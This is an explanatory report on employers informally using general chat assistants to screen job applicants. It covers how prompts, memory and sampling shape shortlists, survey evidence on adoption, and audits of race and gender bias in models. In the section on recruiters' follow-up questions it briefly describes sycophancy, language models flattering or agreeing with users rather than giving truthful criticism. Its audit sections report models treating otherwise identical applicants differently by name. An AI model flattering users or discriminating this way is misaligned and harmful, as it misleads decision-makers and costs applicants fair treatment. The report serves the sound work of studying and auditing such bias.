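# Auditing general-purpose chat models used informally for hiring and lending decisions

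## What happens when applicant data is pasted into a general chat assistant?

A chat assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Copilot, is a general-purpose product that answers typed requests and is not built for any one kind of decision. Recruiters and managers nevertheless use chat assistants to judge job applicants and staff, and a loan officer can use one to judge a borrower's file. Much of this use is improvised. People type whatever question comes to mind, with no fixed wording, no tested configuration and no bias audit, which is a check of whether a selection method disadvantages people of a particular race, sex or other protected group. An employer that buys a dedicated tool, meaning software built or sold for screening applicants or scoring credit, can audit that product and know roughly what it has tested, but with improvised use it is hard to define what product to audit.

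Suppose a recruiter has twenty applications for one office administrator vacancy. The recruiter pastes the job advert into a chat assistant, attaches the résumés and asks for the best five. In about a minute, the assistant returns five names, each with a sentence of praise. The recruiter invites those five to interview.

For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 American recruiting professionals between September and December 2025. One asks ChatGPT for a percentage match between a candidate's résumé and the job description, and described the result as "a helpful tip". Another, a chief executive, had not wanted to hire an applicant whom a team member already knew, but hired her after ChatGPT shortlisted her and her take-home assessments went well.

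### From the prompt to the shortlist

A language model is a program that starts from a text, called the prompt, computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), adds one token, and repeats. Our recruiter typed only part of the prompt. The system prompt comes before the question and contains instructions that the developer or the employer's IT department writes and the user normally never sees. Many products then add instructions the user has saved, such as "be brief" or "we are a fast-moving start-up". If the memory feature is on, they may also add notes from earlier conversations. If a recruiter complained last month about losing staff to parental leave, that remark could be in today's prompt.

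Two recruiters who type the same words into a chat assistant may send the model different prompts. The assistant's developer can also rewrite the system prompt, or replace the model under the same product name, without the recruiter doing anything. In contrast, the vendor of a dedicated tool can write one prompt or scoring rule, fix the model version, and use the same configuration for every applicant until the vendor decides to change it.

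The assistant then has to convert each résumé file to text, and a two-column layout or scanned page can come out scrambled or half empty. Twenty long résumés may also exceed what the product can give the model at once, so some products retrieve only the passages that seem to match the question. The recruiter may get no warning that the model received only part of a résumé. The model also receives names, graduation dates, home addresses and details such as membership of a women's football club along with the qualifications. Dedicated software can first sort a résumé into fixed fields and exclude some of them from the scoring.

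Then the model writes its answer, and chance enters. Most chat products do not always take the likeliest next token; they draw one at random according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. If the model gives token *i* a raw score *z<sub>i</sub>*, the probability of drawing it at temperature *T* is

*p<sub>i</sub>* = exp(*z<sub>i</sub>*/*T*) / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> exp(*z<sub>j</sub>*/*T*).

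Suppose the model has listed four names and is choosing the fifth from two candidates with raw scores of 2.0 and 1.5, where each name is a single token. At a temperature of 1, it picks the first candidate 62% of the time. At 0.2, it does so 92% of the time, and as the temperature approaches zero, the rate approaches 100%. At ordinary settings, a borderline applicant can therefore make the list on one run and miss it on the next, even with the same résumé and question.

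The ordinary chat window has no temperature control, whereas a vendor that reaches the model through a programming interface can often set the temperature low. HireVue's *2025 Global Guide to AI in Hiring* (2025), from a company that sells interviewing and assessment software, describes the AI in its own assessments as "static and deterministic", meaning that it does not learn during use and its output is repeatable. This is a vendor's description of its own product, and a deterministic tool can still repeat the same bias for every applicant. But if a tool is static and deterministic, an auditor's test results will still apply when the tool is used later.

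Recruiters often follow up on a chat assistant's first answer. They might ask why it didn't choose the candidate from the insurance firm, tell it to drop anyone who would have to relocate, or say they need somebody who will suit a young team. The model receives each message along with the earlier conversation, so its second list depends on the first list and on the recruiter's hints. Surati and colleagues point to earlier research on sycophancy, the tendency of language models to flatter or agree with a user when criticism would be more truthful. The reasons given for each candidate also deserve some suspicion, because they are generated text too and may not reflect what caused the model to rank one candidate above another.

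The recruiter formally makes the decision, but for the fifteen applicants who are not on the list, that may mean never opening their files. One recruiter whom Surati and colleagues interviewed screens candidates with her office's internal generative AI tool and does not feel obliged to double-check the ones it filters out.

The recruiters in the same study also used assistants before anybody applied, to write job descriptions, interview questions and scoring rubrics, and later to summarise interviews. One director of recruitment described a team that used an AI-written rubric without reviewing it. The seventh item did not belong there, and nobody noticed until the team was wondering whether it should have asked the candidates about it. A test of shortlists alone would miss this kind of influence.

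Afterwards, a chat thread remains in one person's account, unless that person deletes it. The thread does not normally show the system prompt, the temperature or the notes drawn from memory. Interviews do not fill this gap very well either. Surati and colleagues warn that their participants may not have recalled specific prompts accurately, and three of the 22 withheld details of their work, citing company policy. A dedicated tool can store every applicant, score and software version in one database that auditors can use, whereas improvised use of a chat assistant leaves few logs that anyone but the user can read.

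### What an audit would look for

American law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact, and European and British law draw a similar line between direct and indirect discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected trait such as race or sex. It may be occurring if the assistant would list an applicant called Daniel but leaves out the same résumé under the name Danielle. Disparate impact means that a neutral-looking practice selects one protected group less often, without adequate justification. For example, a recruiter who tells the assistant to exclude anyone with a gap in employment may exclude more women than men, even without mentioning sex.

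Auditors measure disparate impact with selection rates. A group's selection rate is the share of its members who are selected, and its impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. Suppose the twenty applicants are ten men and ten women, and there are five places. The most even split possible is three of one and two of the other, which gives selection rates of 30% and 20%, so even a perfectly fair method would produce an impact ratio no higher than 0.67. A single chat therefore gives an auditor almost no information about disparate impact. Measuring it requires pooling many chats, which may each use a different prompt.

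The standard test for disparate treatment is the correspondence audit, an experiment that submits applications that are identical except for a signal of group membership, usually the name. A researcher puts a name common among white Americans on one copy of a résumé and a name common among Black Americans on another, submits each copy many times because the answers vary, and compares the results. Since everything else is equal, a consistent difference must come from the name. The experiment cannot detect the employment-gap rule above, because both copies have the same gap and the rule rejects both.

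### Three ways the model reaches the recruiter

In the first case, the recruiter uses a personal account without the employer's approval. In May 2025 SHRM, the American association of human-resources professionals, described this as "shadow AI", meaning employees' use of unauthorised AI tools to work faster or better. It listed bias in recruiting, promotion and pay decisions among the risks. It also cited a 2024 report by Microsoft and LinkedIn in which 78% of AI users brought their own tools to work, though that figure covers all kinds of tasks. The employer is responsible for the hiring decision but has no access to the conversation that shaped it.

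In the second case, which looks more legitimate, the employer has bought and approved a general assistant, and a recruiter uses it for a purpose that nobody tested. Such approval tends to resolve questions of security and confidentiality, but it does not establish whether the assistant ranks applicants fairly. An employee who already uses the approved assistant to edit emails needs no new permission to rank applicants with it.

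Use in this second setting is growing fast. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI staff and two academics paid as OpenAI contractors, examined ChatGPT Enterprise, the version that organisations buy and administer centrally. The volume of text it produced grew about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Among firms that had already adopted it by June 2025, volume grew nearly fourfold, so the growth did not come only from new customers. Use spread across job functions and seniority levels, and early-career workers sent many more messages than senior ones. Automated systems classified the messages and no researcher read individual ones, so the data show how widely the product was used but not how anyone worded a question about a candidate. The data also exclude personal accounts.

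*Work at the Frontier* (Chin and Richmond, 2026), another OpenAI study, sorted more than 800,000 work messages from US users by the occupation that traditionally does each task. Excluding generic work such as writing emails, 43.5% of the messages concerned an occupation other than the user's own. Among users with a typical volume of messages, these made up a slightly larger share of all messages in the smallest workspaces (18.9%) than in workspaces with more than a hundred seats (16.3%). Chin and Richmond suggest that users in small workspaces may have no specialist colleague to hand the task to. They give no figure for hiring, but the owner of a six-person firm who needs a bookkeeper may likewise have no training in recruitment and no recruiter to ask.

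The third case is a dedicated tool that runs on the same model as the chat assistant. A software vendor, or the employer's own engineers, connects to the model through a programming interface, writes one prompt, chooses the settings and sends every applicant's data through it. Audit results for the tool would not carry over to the assistant, or vice versa, because the prompt, file handling and temperature all differ. The distinction is less clear when a recruiting team saves and shares one prompt, because its wording is then fixed but the stored instructions, memory and model version can still change.

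### How common is it?

The available surveys do not measure how common it is to use general chat models informally to evaluate job applicants. They cover related questions, and the most relevant ones have commercial sponsors.

The best-known figure comes from an online poll of 1,342 US managers, commissioned in June 2025 by Resume Builder, a résumé-writing software company. About 65% said they used AI at work, and 94% of those used it for decisions about the people who report to them, which gives the headline figure of six in ten managers. Nearly all the AI users relied mainly on a general assistant, with 53% naming ChatGPT, 29% Copilot and 16% Gemini. Among those who used AI to manage people, majorities used it to determine raises (78%), promotions (77%), layoffs (66%) and dismissals (64%). About a fifth of this group let AI decide without human input all the time (5%) or often (16%), which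 is roughly 13% of all the managers polled.

The law firm Proskauer saw the poll as a sign that managers may use AI in personnel decisions more than their employers realise, and warned of disparate impact. But all the poll's figures are hard to interpret. Axios cautions in *Managers let AI assess raises, promotions, even layoffs, survey finds* that a manager who has AI tidy the notes for a performance review could give the same answers as one who asks ChatGPT whom to lay off next. The respondents came from an online panel and had to meet minimum requirements for age, income and education. The poll also concerned existing staff, so it is evidence about managers' habits and only indirectly about hiring.

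HireVue's 2025 hiring poll covered more than 4,000 human-resources leaders and employees, and found that 72% of the HR professionals used AI weekly, up from 58% a year earlier. It also found that 61% used ChatGPT at work and 35% used AI to screen résumés. These last two figures add up to less than 100%, so it is possible that none of the people who screened résumés with AI used ChatGPT. The guide does not explain how HireVue drew its sample. HireVue's *2026 Global AI in Hiring Report* (2026), which covered over 3,100 hiring managers, found that 77% of HR teams used AI regularly.

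Resume Genius' *2026 Hiring Trends Report* (2026), from another seller of résumé software, shows the steepest rise: 58% of US hiring managers said they used AI to screen résumés and applications, up from 35% in 2025. The report's text gives a sample of 1,500 people, but its note on method gives a target of 1,000. It also found that a fifth of organisations do not tell candidates about their use of AI. Results depend heavily on how the question is worded. In Resume Genius' *2026 Hiring Insights Report* (2026), a separate poll of 1,000 hiring managers, only 19% used AI to screen applications out before a person had seen them. *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI During the Recruitment Process* (Bramwell, 2026) reported from the same poll that AI mainly supported administrative and early-stage tasks. None of these percentages separates the use of chat assistants from the use of applicant-tracking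 software with an AI feature.

Academic figures are lower and somewhat better documented. Stephany, Teutloff and Leone (2026), in *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects*, surveyed 1,725 people with hiring experience, nearly all in Britain and the United States, in August and September 2025. Microsoft, which makes Copilot, funded the work. Two thirds (67.0%) used tools such as ChatGPT or Claude at least weekly in their own work, but only 36.3% used AI at least weekly for HR purposes, and 26.2% never did. The examples in the HR question were sourcing platforms and automated candidate scoring. A recruiter who pastes résumés into ChatGPT might well have answered no, so the 36.3% could miss some of these recruiters. In Germany, *AI-Augmented Human Resource Management* (2026) found that candidate screening was among the most common uses of AI in HR departments, while over 20% of respondents reported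 no AI tools in their department.

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports official firm-level statistics from a US Census Bureau survey that about 117,000 businesses answered, a response rate of around 10%. Between November 2025 and January 2026, 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function. *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (Grundy and Breaux, 2026) lists human resources among the 15 functions in the questionnaire, but not among the top three. The third, information technology, was reported by 41% of the firms that used AI, so at most about 7% of all firms used it in human resources.

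Seven per cent and Resume Genius's 58% can both be accurate. Most firms are small, and many will not have hired anyone in the period, whereas the polls survey people who hire. Weighting also affects the estimates. The Federal Reserve (2026) compared estimates of AI adoption from late 2025 that ranged from 18% of firms to 78% in a different survey that weights firms by employment. The Census ceiling also applies only to use that a firm would report as its own. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that workers used AI for work tasks in 23% of firms, including some that had not adopted AI themselves. Use through personal accounts belongs in this last group. Document analysis, the task closest to reading résumés, was reported in 47% of the cases where workers used generative AI.

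International surveys mostly measure workplace software more broadly. Euronews (2025) reported on a study for the European Commission which found that a quarter of Europe's workplaces used algorithms or AI to automate decisions traditionally made by managers, including recruitment. The OECD found that 90% of managers in the United States, and 79% on average in four European countries, worked for firms with at least one software tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. Both figures include scheduling and monitoring software unrelated to chat assistants. A survey could settle the matter by asking respondents whether, in the past month, they had put an applicant's details into a general chat assistant and asked for a judgement, but none of the figures above measures this.

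## Do chat models favour applicants by race or gender?

When a chat assistant picks a shortlist, it replaces the judgement of a person, who may also be biased. Economists have measured human bias with correspondence audits for decades. Most studies of chat models (the language models inside chat assistants) copy that design, so the human results are the natural place to start.

### How human recruiters treat identical résumés

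For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan sent 4,870 invented résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. They randomly assigned each résumé a first name that birth records showed to be distinctively white or distinctively Black. Employers called back 9.65% of the résumés with white names and 6.45% of those with Black names, so an applicant with a white name needed about ten applications to get one callback and an applicant with a Black name needed about fifteen. Better qualifications did not close the gap. A stronger résumé raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for white names and from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black names, a rise too small to distinguish from chance.

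In the largest modern experiment, *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters sent more than 83,000 applications for entry-level jobs to 108 of the biggest American companies. A distinctively Black name lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points, or about 9% of the contact rate for Black applicants. The most discriminatory fifth of firms accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Men and women did equally well on average because some firms favoured men and others favoured women.

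Racial gaps in hiring also depend on the kind of job. In *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs*, Braun, Bushnell and colleagues (2026) analysed 36,880 applications they sent for fictitious new graduates in 2016 and 2017. Black men trailed white men by 5.1 points in management jobs and by 1.7 points in office and administrative support. Credentials randomly added to some résumés, such as a sales internship or programming skills, narrowed the gaps only in jobs where employers can check applicants against firm criteria. A recruiter who asks a chat assistant who would "fit in" also leaves much to judgement, but showing that a model behaves as people do would take a separate experiment.

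A name is an imperfect signal of race. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), an audit of AI résumé screening, notes that names also suggest social class, region and immigration history, and that names popular with highly educated mothers signal race less strongly. Two audits that use different names can therefore get different results on the same model.

### The 85% figure from document-matching models

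This happened within a single study in 2024. Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested three embedding models, which are relatives of chat models but do a different job. An embedding model converts a text into a long list of numbers, called a vector, in such a way that texts with similar content get similar vectors. To screen résumés, the researchers computed a vector **v**<sub>*r*</sub> for each résumé and **v**<sub>*d*</sub> for each job description, scaled both to length one, and took their inner product:

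sim(*r*, *d*) = ⟨**v**<sub>*r*</sub>, **v**<sub>*d*</sub>⟩.

The closer this number is to 1, the better the match. Wilson and Caliskan used 554 real résumés and 571 job descriptions from nine occupations. They kept the best-matching 10% of résumés for each job description and checked whether each group's names appeared equally often among them.

Each test covered one model and one occupation. White names came out significantly ahead in 85.1% of the tests and Black names in 8.6%. Male names came out ahead in 51.9% and female names in 11.1%. When only men were compared, white names came out ahead in every test. The percentages count large and small differences alike, so they do not mean that white applicants won 85% of the places.

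The result also depended on how common the names were. In the main experiment, the white names appeared about 5.5 times as often as the Black names in a large collection of text, to mirror the make-up of the American population. Wilson and Caliskan then repeated the experiment with white names that were as common as the Black ones. The pattern reversed, with Black names ahead in 51.9% of tests and white names in 22.2%. The first set of names is probably closer to real applications, where most white applicants have common names. But the reversal makes it hard to argue that the models were responding to race itself rather than to how common a name was.

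### Early results from chat models

The first audits of chat models disagreed. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern*, a later audit of ChatGPT, describes two studies that tested the same version of ChatGPT 3.5 on résumé screening. One found extensive racial and gender bias, while the other found neither but did find discrimination based on pregnancy and political affiliation.

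In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), Gaebler, Goel and colleagues used a public records request to obtain applications for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district. They kept the 801 applicants who had supplied both a résumé and a recorded interview. They made eight versions of each applicant's file, one for every combination of four racial groups and two genders, by changing the name, the pronouns and other obvious clues. They then asked eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral to summarise each candidate and give a hiring recommendation from 1 to 5.

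The models rated women moderately higher than men. They also generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates moderately higher than white ones, although Mistral's models showed smaller differences by race. The published version, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), describes the same pattern as slightly favouring women and non-white candidates. In its supplemental material, which covers eleven models, Gaebler and colleagues convert the ratings into hiring decisions. Hiring rates differed by a few percentage points, and the differences were largest when the employer was most selective.

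An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 invented résumés from 0 to 100. The résumés were for 20 kinds of entry-level job, with work history, education and skills drawn at random from realistic distributions. Compared with white men who had similar qualifications, Black women scored 0.38 points higher, white women 0.22 points higher, and Black men 0.30 points lower.

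GPT-3.5 mostly gave scores in multiples of five, so a small average difference can mean that a few applicants' scores changed by a full step. An average difference of 0.30 would result if about six in every hundred Black men scored five points lower than they would have as white men, say 75 instead of 80, and the rest scored the same. If the pass mark is 80, some of those six would lose their interview. About 35% of all applicants scored at least 80. Compared with white men, Black men were 1.4 percentage points less likely to do so, white women 1.4 points more likely, and Black women 1.7 points more likely.

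The team later also tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. Their own summary on VoxDev, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), reports that all five models scored women higher and that most scored Black men lower than white men. It estimates that biases of this size could affect about 150,000 Black men in the American labour force if employers use such tools for entry-level jobs.

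These results look very different from Wilson and Caliskan's, probably in large part because the models do different things. An embedding model measures how similar two documents are, and a name is part of one of those documents. A chat model produces a judgement, and its developer has trained it further to give good answers, often with the specific aim of avoiding prejudice. The studies also used different measures. Wilson and Caliskan counted how many tests showed a significant difference, whereas the other two teams measured the size of the difference. Even the embedding models did not reliably favour white applicants, as the experiment with equally common names showed.

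Gaebler and An also report different results on race. An's résumés were short and uniform, so the name was a larger share of the information the model received, whereas Gaebler's applications from teachers included pages of interview transcript. An also reported results for Black men and Black women separately, which showed differences that an audit of race alone would mostly have missed. Across both sexes, GPT-3.5 scored Black candidates only 0.07 points below white ones, a difference barely distinguishable from chance, because the women's advantage nearly cancelled the men's penalty.

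The evidence on gender is more consistent. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a study set in Japan, reviews earlier work. In one study, David Rozado tested 22 models on 70 professions, and nearly every model preferred women. In another, seven of ten models were biased against men in at least one industry.

This preference for women depends on what a manager asks. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models were more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé, in some cases three times as likely, and rated her as better qualified. They still recommended paying her less, and some suggested about 89 cents for each dollar they would offer a man. In an audit of 42 prompt templates summarised in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), models gave the least favourable advice about people with names common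 among Black women, the group that scored highest in An's experiment.

### Fourteen models on one test

All of the models that Gaebler and An tested are now old. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison, covering fourteen models released by eight developers between 2023 and April 2026. It used about 6,000 real American job postings and created four pairs of candidates for each, or 24,024 pairs per model. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. A second experiment compared men with women in 48,048 pairs per model.

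The researchers showed each model one candidate at a time and instructed it to act as a hiring manager, answering only "yes" or "no" on whether to invite the candidate to a phone interview. They set the temperature to zero, so that the model always gave its most likely answer, and turned off the hidden reasoning that OpenAI's GPT-5 models can do before they reply.

Only pairs with two different answers affect the result. If *b* is the number of pairs in which only the white candidate gets a yes, *c* the number in which only the Black candidate does, and *n* the total number of pairs, then the gap in percentage points is

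gap = 100 × (*b* − *c*)/*n*.

For GPT-3.5 Turbo, *b* was 953 and *c* was 443, which gives a gap of 2.12 points in favour of white names. The table shows Gao and colleagues' results for all fourteen models. Positive numbers mean the model favoured white or male candidates, and negative numbers mean it favoured Black or female ones. The last column, calculated from their counts, is the share of Black–white pairs in which the two candidates received different answers.

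| Model | Release | White minus Black (points) | Men minus women (points) | Race pairs with different answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2023 | +2.12 | +1.92 | 5.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2024 | −0.35 | −5.80 | 9.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 2024 | −0.61 | −1.85 | 3.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2024 | −3.01 | −0.84 | 15.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2024 | −0.16 | −0.53 | 3.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2025 | −0.37 | −0.03 | 8.1% |
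| GPT-oss-120b | 2025 | −0.16 | −0.68 | 11.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2025 | −1.04 | −2.12 | 9.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2025 | −0.70 | −0.41 | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2025 | −0.40 | not tested | 6.9% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 2026 | −1.04 | −0.63 | 5.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 2026 | −0.14 | +0.11 | 7.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2026 | −0.67 | −0.18 | 2.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 2026 | −1.60 | −0.67 | 5.9% |

(The paper dates Claude Haiku 4.5 to October 2024, but Anthropic released it a year later.)

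GPT-3.5 Turbo was the only model that favoured white names and the only one that significantly favoured men. Of the thirteen later models, seven clearly favoured Black names. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast also favoured Black names, but only slightly, and the result was not statistically significant after correcting for the fourteen models tested. For the other four, the gap was indistinguishable from zero. Ten of the twelve later models in the gender experiment favoured women, and two showed no gap.

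Gao and colleagues stress that GPT-3.5 Turbo's racial gap is larger than the human gap, which they put at 1.6 percentage points. But Kline and colleagues' own headline figure for the human gap is 2.1 points, about the same as the model's. The callback rates were very different, however, at 91% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 24% for the companies.

GPT-5.4 mini had no measurable racial gap, yet in 7.4% of pairs it accepted one candidate and rejected the other, although they differed only in name (see the last column of the table). That is a higher share than for GPT-3.5 Turbo. These split decisions favoured each race about equally often, so they cancelled out in the overall comparison. Some may be noise, since commercially hosted models do not always give the same answer to the same prompt, even at temperature zero, and the paper does not report results for submitting the same candidate twice. The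 inconsistency still matters to a rejected applicant, even if it affects people of another race equally often.

### Did the bias really reverse, and why?

Gao and colleagues describe their results as a reversal across model generations. Their claim about newer models is well supported, since none of the thirteen they tested, from eight developers, favours white names. The evidence about earlier models comes only from GPT-3.5 Turbo, the one 2023 model in the study.

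Researchers also agree least about GPT-3.5. In Gaebler's experiment it rated women and minority candidates higher, in An's it scored women higher and Black men lower, and in Gao's it favoured white men, by both race and gender. OpenAI sold several versions under that name. Gaebler's supplement lists one from January 2024, while Gao and colleagues date theirs to May 2023. If the version explains the difference, the change between generations may be real and may have happened around the start of 2024. But the three teams also gave the model different documents and asked for different kinds of answer, and either could explain the conflicting results.

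Gao and colleagues suggest alignment training as the cause. After a model has learned from a large body of text, its developer trains it again to make its answers helpful and inoffensive, often using human ratings of sample answers. On this account, early models reproduced the prejudice in their training text, later ones overcorrected, and the newest are settling near neutrality. Gaebler's and An's teams offer similar guesses about the models they tested.

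The idea is plausible, but none of these studies tested it. A direct test would run the same audit on a model before and after alignment training. Comparing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-5.4 mini cannot isolate the effect of that training, because the two also differ in size, source text and much else. Such differences could matter considerably. Meta's small Llama 3.1 favoured Black names by 3.01 points, while its larger Llama 3.3, released four months later, favoured them by a negligible 0.16 points.

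Gao and colleagues' table gives little support to their claim that models which favour Black names also tend to favour women, a pattern one would expect if a single kind of training caused both. Across the thirteen models with both results, the correlation between the race and gender gaps is about 0.3. Without GPT-3.5 Turbo it is about −0.07, effectively zero. Claude 3 Haiku had by far the largest preference for women but no clear preference by race, while Llama 3.1 had the largest preference for Black names and only a modest one for women.

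Other evidence from 2026 suggests that bias by name in current models is small. *Minimal But Conditional*, a July 2026 preprint, audited three current models, including one open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The study first checked that the models could tell strong candidates from weak ones, since a model that ignores the résumé would also show no bias. It then tried to provoke discrimination by weakening the candidates, loosening the prompt and mentioning "culture fit". Bias by race and gender stayed very small, although the open-weight model reacted to a few explicit signals of minority status. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* describes a preregistered experiment by Vohra and Ravikiran in which none of 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction.

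The researchers behind these results tested the models through programming interfaces, using carefully prepared files. The models in Gao's panel are also mostly the smaller, cheaper ones sold under labels such as "mini", "Flash" and "Haiku". A recruiter typing into a chat window may be using a larger model that reasons before it answers, draws on earlier conversations and processes all the résumés together.

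### Real applicants with their names removed

Differences in selection rates can also come from the rest of the résumé, such as where applicants studied or what jobs they have held, and a correspondence audit cannot detect these. In *Evaluating the promise and pitfalls of LLMs in hiring decisions*, Anzenberg, Chandrasekar and colleagues looked for such differences in about 10,000 real pairings of candidates and jobs from 2023 and 2024. They all work for Eightfold AI, which sells a dedicated tool for matching candidates to jobs, and they compared it with general models that employers could use instead. They removed names and contact details, had each system score every candidate, and counted a score around the median or above as a selection. They used candidates' self-reported race and gender only to calculate impact ratios.

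For the general models, the lowest impact ratio between any two racial groups ranged from 0.64 to 0.81, compared with 0.957 for Eightfold's tool. Gender made less difference, and GPT-4o's results for men and women were almost equal. Eightfold's tool was also better at predicting which candidates had gone on to an interview, an offer or a job.

The impact ratios for the general models are low enough to cause concern. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb, American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. But the names had been removed, so this cannot be the kind of bias that Gao and An measured. Anzenberg and colleagues attribute the ratios to "inherent bias within the LLMs", but their data cannot establish this because the groups may also have differed in how well their experience matched the jobs. A small group can also determine the lowest ratio. GPT-4o's lowest ratio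 came from comparing Native American candidates, 59% of whom passed, with Asian candidates, 77% of whom passed. Among Black candidates, 66% passed.

The comparison may also favour Eightfold's tool for two other reasons. Eightfold trained it on hiring data specifically to keep such ratios high, whereas the general models got one prompt and no tuning. And if the recruiters in the data could see Eightfold's scores when they chose whom to interview, their choices would have been easier for the tool to predict.

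Gaebler and colleagues ran a similar check on their Texas teachers before altering any names. When only candidates with the top rating of 5 counted as selected, GPT-3.5 selected Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. With a pass mark of 4, it selected white applicants more often, and with 3 there was hardly any difference. The samples were small, so chance may have played a part, but the same ratings could make an employer look biased in either direction, depending on the pass mark it chose.

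### Age, disability and other traits

Researchers have studied traits other than race and gender far less. Kline and colleagues found that human recruiters were 0.6 percentage points less likely to reply to applicants whose graduation dates put them over 40. A chat model that receives a full résumé can infer an applicant's age from the same dates.

*Minimal But Conditional* comes closest to testing this in current models. The three models it tested preferred candidates who appeared more experienced. Most of this apparent bias against the young came from the way the researchers had built the résumés, but a modest effect remained when the prompt was casual, which is how many people write to a chat assistant.

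On disability, Wilson and Caliskan cite a 2024 experiment by Kate Glazko and colleagues in which ChatGPT gave the top rank to résumés listing a disability-related award only 25% of the time. An award would normally help an applicant, so the result suggests that mentioning disability hurt them. However, the experiment used an old model and doesn't show how chat models treat applicants whose disability appears only as a gap in employment.

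### What a gap of one or two points means

A single applicant may be unable to notice a small gap. At the cut-off in An's experiment, a Black man who sent out a hundred applications would pass one or two fewer screenings than an equally qualified white man. The same gap matters more when screening is much stricter. If 5% of white applicants and 3% of Black applicants pass, a white applicant needs 20 applications on average to pass once, and a Black applicant needs 33.

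It also matters whether the next employer has the same bias. Kline and colleagues found human discrimination concentrated in certain companies, so an applicant who loses out at one may be judged fairly at another. If many employers rely on the same model, the same bias could affect an applicant at each of them. It is hard to say how far this happens with improvised use, because every recruiter prompts the model differently.

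An employer with thousands of applicants can count the effect. If 5,000 white and 5,000 Black people apply, and the model selects Black applicants at a rate two points lower, about 100 Black applicants miss out. Whether the impact ratio shows a problem depends on how selective the employer is. If the favoured group's selection rate is *p* and the gap is *g*, then

impact ratio = (*p* − *g*)/*p* = 1 − *g*/*p*.

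With a two-percentage-point gap in selection rates, an employer that selects 25% of the favoured group has an impact ratio of 0.92, which passes the four-fifths rule. If it selects 10%, the ratio is exactly 0.8, and at 5% it is 0.6. Strict selection may also widen the gap, since Gaebler and colleagues found the largest differences when the bar was highest. Some models fail the rule even at a moderate selection rate. In Gao's gender experiment, Claude 3 Haiku answered yes for about a quarter of candidates, and its 5.8-point preference for women gives men an impact ratio of about 0.79.

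When recruiters use chat models informally, those 10,000 applications would rarely pass through one account. They might be spread over 500 vacancies, each with ten white and ten Black applicants. With a two-point gap, Black applicants would lose one place in every five vacancies. No recruiter could distinguish that loss from chance variation in who applied, but across all 500 vacancies the employer would still have turned away the same hundred people.

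## How far does the measured bias depend on how the question is put?

The audits of GPT-3.5 disagreed about whom the model favoured. One possible reason is that the teams used different decision formats, meaning the form of answer they requested. Recruiters vary the format too, usually without thinking about it. One asks "is she worth interviewing?", another asks for marks out of ten, and a third uploads all the applications and asks for the best five. If the format changes the bias, an audit of one format may not apply to the others.

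### Scores, yes-or-no answers and rankings

The best evidence that format matters comes from charity rather than hiring. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) gave 14 models 600 invented appeals for help with rent, medical bills or education costs, and varied the claimants' names. When the models rated each appeal alone from 1 to 5, Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than white ones and Asian claimants 0.05 points higher. When the same models ranked several appeals together, Asian claimants came 0.067 places lower than white ones, and Black claimants did about as well as white ones. These effects are small; a gap of 0.067 places amounts to losing one place in about fifteen rankings. But an auditor who tried only one format would have reported either favouritism towards Asian claimants or a penalty against them, depending on the format.

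*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested whether the same reversal occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage (deciding which patients need urgent care). The study used twelve files from each field and put 40 different names on each file. Five current models judged the files: GPT-5.6 Terra (OpenAI), Claude Sonnet 5 (Anthropic), Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google), Kimi K3 (Moonshot) and Qwen3.5 (Alibaba). Each model gave ratings from 1 to 5, yes-or-no decisions, and rankings of four candidates with ties allowed. The study took 40,726 requests, including side experiments.

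The reversal did not appear. The researchers had planned 36 comparisons, which compared three minority groups with white applicants, and women with men, in each field and format. About two of the 36 would look significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold, so the researchers corrected for the number of tests. After the correction, none was statistically significant. In the hiring ratings, Black applicants scored 0.047 points higher than white applicants, about half the advantage that Lukk had found for Black claimants. In the yes-or-no format, the models shortlisted 56% of job applicants, and the gap between Black and white applicants was 0.2 percentage points, well within the margin of error.

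### How to hide a comparison inside a ranking

Rankings are harder to audit. If a researcher submits one application under four names and allows ties, the reasonable answer is a four-way tie. All five models gave that answer every time, so their rankings provide no estimate of bias.

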